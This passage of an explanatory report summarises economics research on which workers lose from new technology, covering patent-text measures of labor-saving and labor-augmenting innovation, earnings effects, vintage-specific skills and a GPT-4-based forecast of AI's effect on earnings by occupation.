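The minus sign means that the average worker would pay to prevent the third subsidy. Workers at the 80th percentile of earnings would pay about 3.6%, and those in the top tenth would pay 5.3%. Only the lowest-paid fifth would gain, because a new match is often better than the one they have.

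The third policy is drastic, however, because takeovers of rivals' products account for only a small part of growth in the model. By the model's growth formula, adding a full percentage point this way would require the rate at which firms lose product lines to rise from about 0.09 a year to about 0.37. A smaller subsidy would displace far fewer people.

Workers in the model also spend everything they earn and have no savings, unemployment insurance or retraining, a limit the economists acknowledge. This simplification probably exaggerates the harm, especially for high earners, who are the most likely to have savings.

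The benefit to low earners is also doubtful because the model understates how much rivals' innovation hurts them. The pass-through of losses to the lowest-paid quarter is 0.01 in the model but 0.26 in the data, close to the average for all workers. The model fits the top 5% much better, with 0.84 against 0.95. Its prediction that more creative destruction would hurt high earners therefore has better support than its prediction that the lowest-paid would gain.

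## What do patent texts show about which workers lose from new technology?

Share prices show how much an invention is worth to a firm, but not which employees it affects. The same payment software may replace a clerk's work and help an accountant. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, last revised November 2025), Kogan, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller of Northwestern University therefore compared the text of patents with descriptions of what people do at work.

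They distinguish labor-saving technology, which does a task in place of the worker, from labor-augmenting technology, which makes the worker more productive at it. In their model, technology improves when capital gets cheaper, and capital includes software and production methods as well as machines. Cheaper capital affects the pay for a task in two opposite ways. Firms use less labor for each unit of the task, but they also want more of the task because it costs less. The change in pay is proportional to

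ψ − ν,

where ψ measures how much demand for a task grows when it gets cheaper, and ν measures how easily capital replaces labor in doing it. The model fits the data with ψ at 1.2 and ν at 1.7 for routine tasks and 0.9 for non-routine ones. Better capital then lowers the pay for routine tasks and raises it for non-routine tasks.

### Matching patents to tasks

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to sort tasks into these two groups, based on job descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a catalog of American occupations. They defined a task as routine if workers do it by following explicit rules, so that a machine could be programmed to do it. GPT-4 labeled 62% of tasks routine, 15% non-routine and 22% mixed, according to slides for the paper. The economists counted the mixed tasks as non-routine.

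The share of an occupation's tasks that GPT-4 labeled routine has a correlation of 0.81 with an established index of routine work. But GPT-4 learned from text written after the period under study, so knowledge of which jobs machines took over could have influenced its labels. The economists got similar results when they had GPT-4 sort tasks by the experience each task requires.

Next they selected breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Each patent's score is based on this comparison, using later patents from the next five years, and those in the top tenth qualify. Jeff Bezos's patent on buying with one click is an example.

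They then compared each breakthrough patent with each occupation's routine and non-routine tasks, using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words with related meanings have similar lists, so a patent can match a job description even if the two use different words. For each document, the economists averaged its words' lists, giving more weight to words common in that document but rare elsewhere. The match score measures how similar the two averages are. They counted only the closest fifth of matches, scored from 0 to 1.

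As a check, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 10,000 patented inventions could do some of an occupation's tasks. It answered yes for 86% of the five occupations whose routine tasks were closest to the patent and for 4% of the five most distant. When they asked whether the invention could make workers more productive at non-routine tasks, the figures were 83% and 10%.

The last step combines the scores into a measure of technology exposure:

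ξⱼ(*k*, *o*, *t*) = θⱼ(*o*) · log(1 + Σ ρⱼ(*o*, *b*)).

Here ξ is the exposure of occupation *o* in industry *k* in year *t*, and *j* stands for either routine or non-routine tasks. θ is the share of the occupation's tasks of that type, and ρ is the occupation's match score with patent *b*. The sum covers all breakthrough patents granted to firms in the industry that year.

Suppose 60% of a clerk's tasks are routine and the scores for those tasks add up to 1. The clerk's labor-saving exposure is 0.6 × log 2, or 0.42. If the scores added up to 10, it would be 0.6 × log 11, or 1.44. Ten times as much matching innovation multiplies exposure by only about 3.5.

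The same patent can be labor-saving for one occupation and labor-augmenting for another. A patent on a method of copying DNA is closest to the non-routine tasks of biochemists and to the routine tasks of medical laboratory technicians. The measure therefore treats it as a tool for the biochemists and a replacement for some of the technicians' work. An occupation can also face both kinds of patent. A patent on training neural networks is closer to computer programmers' non-routine tasks, while one on installing licensed software is closer to their routine tasks.

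Overall, labor-saving exposure is highest in occupations with middling wages, and labor-augmenting exposure rises with wages.

### What happened to exposed workers

The economists applied the measure to household survey answers linked to Social Security earnings records, covering 2.8 million person-years from 1981 to 2016. They compared people of similar age and past earnings whose jobs had different exposure, after removing changes that affected an entire occupation or industry that year. For example, an order clerk in an industry with many matching patents counts as more exposed than order clerks in industries with fewer.

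The table shows the effects of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile. A group is everyone in the same occupation and industry, and the best-paid 5% are the top earners in their group. The effects are over ten years for groups and five years for individuals.

| | Labor-saving | Labor-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Group's total pay | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Group's employment | −3.9% | +8.3% |
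| Group's average earnings | −0.7% | +0.8% |
| Earnings of incumbent workers | −2.1% | −1.3% |
| Incumbents aged 25 to 35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Incumbents aged 45 to 55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Best-paid 5% of incumbents | −2.6% | −4.6% |
| Earnings of new entrants | +0.3% | +4.1% |
| Probability of job destruction | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| The same for the best-paid 5% | +0.9 points | +3.8 points |

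Labor-saving technology lowers incumbents' earnings by similar amounts whatever their age, education or relative pay, in both white-collar and blue-collar work. Labor-augmenting technology enlarges the group of workers exposed to it and raises the group's total pay, but incumbents' earnings fall, especially for the older and best-paid ones. These losses are mostly in services and in jobs that emphasize cognitive tasks. Neither kind of technology has much effect on people whose jobs center on dealing with others.

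Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, the economists put incumbents' losses at 2.2 to 2.9% for labor-saving technology and 1 to 1.7% for labor-augmenting technology. In their main table, the losses are 1.7 to 2.1% and 0.6 to 1.3%, depending on the controls. They also write in their conclusion that the loss from labor-saving technology is over ten times larger in individual records than in group averages. But they estimate that average earnings fall by 0.4% over five years, so the loss in individual records is roughly five times larger using the table's figures and at most about seven times larger using the text's.

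A group's average pay understates the harm because its members change. Suppose five people earn $30,000 and five earn $60,000, for an average of $45,000. If everyone's pay falls by 2% and one of the lower-paid people leaves, the average rises to about $45,700.

Job destruction could explain about half of the average loss from labor-saving technology. Workers who meet the definition of job destruction have their earnings fall by 94 log points, or about 61%. An extra 1.1% of workers with such a fall lowers average earnings growth by about one point, out of the total of 2.1. By the same calculation, job destruction could explain about three quarters of the loss for the best-paid workers exposed to labor-augmenting technology. Both shares are probably too high, because some of the extra workers may have had earnings growth only just below the cutoff.

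### Skills that lose their value

Kogan and his co-authors attribute the losses from labor-augmenting technology to vintage-specific human capital, meaning skill tied to one generation of technology. That skill loses value when the next generation arrives, so the people who know the old method best have the most to lose. Newcomers who already know the new method can benefit from the same invention.

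In one example, the paper matches a patent on estimating construction costs to the non-routine tasks of architects. Three hypothetical architects might earn $60,000, $90,000 and $120,000 because they differ in skill. If a new system reshuffled their skills at random, each could expect to earn $90,000. The lowest-paid would gain $30,000 on average and the highest-paid would lose $30,000, though the profession as a whole would be no worse off.

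The model combines this reshuffling with a general loss of skill among incumbents. For a given exposure to labor-augmenting technology, a worker's earnings change in proportion to

*g* − β − ω(*s* − *s̄*),

where *g* is the gain from better tools, β is the average loss of skill, and ω measures the strength of the reshuffling. *s* is the logarithm of the worker's skill, and *s̄* is its average among incumbents. If β is larger than *g*, the average incumbent loses even though demand for the work has increased.

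However, high pay can come from a generous employer rather than high skill, and the firms that employ the best-paid 5% are about 45% more productive per worker than those that employ the lowest-paid quarter. The economists therefore ranked workers again by pay relative to their employer's average, by earnings over two years, and by pay adjusted for location and union membership. The best-paid still lost the most, which makes the skill explanation more convincing.

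The evidence from new entrants is weaker. The survey does not track people's occupations continuously, so the economists had to infer who had recently entered an occupation. They compared the entrants' later earnings with what similar incumbents had earned before the technology arrived. The entrant sample has about 57,500 observations, against 1.2 million for incumbents. People who expect to do well with a new technology are also more likely to enter an occupation it affects, so some of the 4.1% gain may reflect who chose to enter.

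### Gains for the rest of the industry

All these losses are relative to less exposed workers, because the comparisons remove industry-wide changes. New technology can also make an industry more productive, so it needs more labor of every kind. To look for such spillovers, the economists compared industries within the same broad sector. When an industry's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its productivity grew by about 6 percentage points more over five years. Its workers' earnings grew by about 2.5% more, after allowing for each worker's own exposure.

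Workers whose tasks the new technology does not affect should therefore gain, while exposed workers could gain or lose overall. Subtracting the 2.1% loss from the 2.5% gain would not give the net effect, because the two figures refer to changes of different sizes in different measures. The estimate of the gain is also less certain, since anything else that helped the more innovative industries in a sector could have raised earnings there.

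### Did the technology cause the losses?

The economists found that workers' past earnings growth did not predict their exposure to labor-saving technology two to five years later. This suggests that firms were not simply developing the technology because workers were scarce or expensive, in which case pay might have fallen back anyway.

They also used a shift-share instrument, which predicts exposure from older inventions in other fields, because a labor shortage that starts today cannot have caused those inventions. A breakthrough in one field often leads to breakthroughs elsewhere years later, so the "shift" is the number of breakthroughs expected in a field, given those in other fields 5 to 20 years earlier. The "share" reflects how often an industry's earlier patents in that field matched an occupation's tasks.

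With this method, labor-saving technology lowers incumbents' earnings by 1.9 to 2.3%, much as before. Labor-augmenting technology lowers them by an average of 0.6 to 1.2%, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. For the best-paid 5%, the loss is still 4.6% and statistically significant. The evidence that labor-augmenting technology lowers earnings is therefore stronger for top earners than for the average incumbent.

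The method assumes that the old inventions are unrelated to other changes in the exposed jobs. This could be wrong if, for instance, decades of progress in computing also made it easier to move some of those jobs abroad.

A more basic problem is that the economists have no data on whether or when employers adopted an invention. They date each patent by the year of its grant, typically three years after the application, but firms may start using the invention well before or after that. Such errors usually make effects look smaller than they are. The measure also assigns each patent to the industry of the firm that owns it, although that firm's customers may be the ones using the invention. Results were similar when the economists also assigned patents to the customers' industries.

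The findings may not hold outside the United States. Kogan and his co-authors cite a study of robots in Germany in which incumbent workers' earnings rose and new entrants lost, the opposite of their result for labor-augmenting technology. They suggest that labor market institutions could be one reason for the difference.

### Earlier versions of the paper

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019) wrote the first version of what became *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* in December 2019. By July 2022, they described their measure as mainly identifying labor-saving innovations and had not yet split it in two.

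*Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, a version by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) with a longer historical view, covers 1850 to 2010. Before 1980, breakthrough patents mostly matched manual tasks, such as those of the glassblowers who lost work to a new machine for making window glass in the early 1900s. Since 1980, innovation has shifted toward cognitive tasks, partly because of computers and electronics.

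In that version, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 1.3% fall in earnings for the average worker and a 2.5% fall for the best-paid. The single measure could not show why the best-paid lost more. After the measure was split, their extra loss appeared almost entirely under labor-augmenting technology.

### A forecast for AI

In an October 2023 draft of *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used their model to predict how AI would affect earnings. They asked GPT-4 whether AI could do each task with little human help. If so, they counted AI as a substitute for the worker, and otherwise as a complement. They also asked whether using AI for the task was already feasible or would be soon.

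These answers do not show how much AI will affect pay, so the economists based their estimate on an earlier case. After e-commerce arrived, order clerks' earnings fell by about 20% over a decade relative to other clerks. The economists assumed that AI would lower earnings in the worst-affected occupation by 10% over five years, before any loss of skill. The table shows some of the resulting five-year forecasts for incumbents.

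| | AI replaces tasks | AI helps with tasks | Skills lose value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | −6.9% | +6.8% | −8.6% | −8.7% |
| Transportation | −5.6% | +5.1% | −6.4% | −6.9% |
| Production | −5.5% | +3.4% | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| Sales | −3.8% | +8.1% | −10.2% | −5.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | −2.0% | +5.8% | −7.3% | −3.5% |
| Management | −0.7% | +4.7% | −5.8% | −1.9% |
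| **All occupations** | **−2.7%** | **+5.0%** | **−6.2%** | **−4.0%** |

The forecast depends heavily on the skill loss in the third column. The model applies the same rate of skill loss everywhere, so the loss is always about 1.26 times the gain from better tools. The more AI helps people in an occupation, the more its existing workers lose from these two effects combined. Without the skill loss, the forecast for all occupations would change from a 4.0% fall to a 2.2% rise, and office workers would roughly break even.

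The economists estimated the rate of skill loss from older technologies. They note that the rate could be much lower for AI, because few people have skills tied to an earlier generation of AI. They also left out the gains from higher productivity across an industry. They trusted their ranking of occupations more than the estimated size of the effects, but even the ranking is now dated, because it relies on GPT-4's assessment of what was feasible in 2023 and AI has become far more capable since.

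Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) mentioned the forecast in an earlier abstract but left it out of the abstract and conclusion of the 2025 revision. The forecast is the closest Kogan has come to publishing a view on AI and jobs, and he does not appear to have made a separate statement on the subject. His current project on patents and large language models uses AI as a research tool.

Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller have continued this line of work without Kogan. *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), written with Huben Liu, presents new measures of workers' exposure over almost two centuries. With another co-author, the three have also studied how AI affects the demand for labor. One difficulty is that AI can take over part of an occupation's work and still increase demand for the occupation, if it makes firms productive enough to expand.
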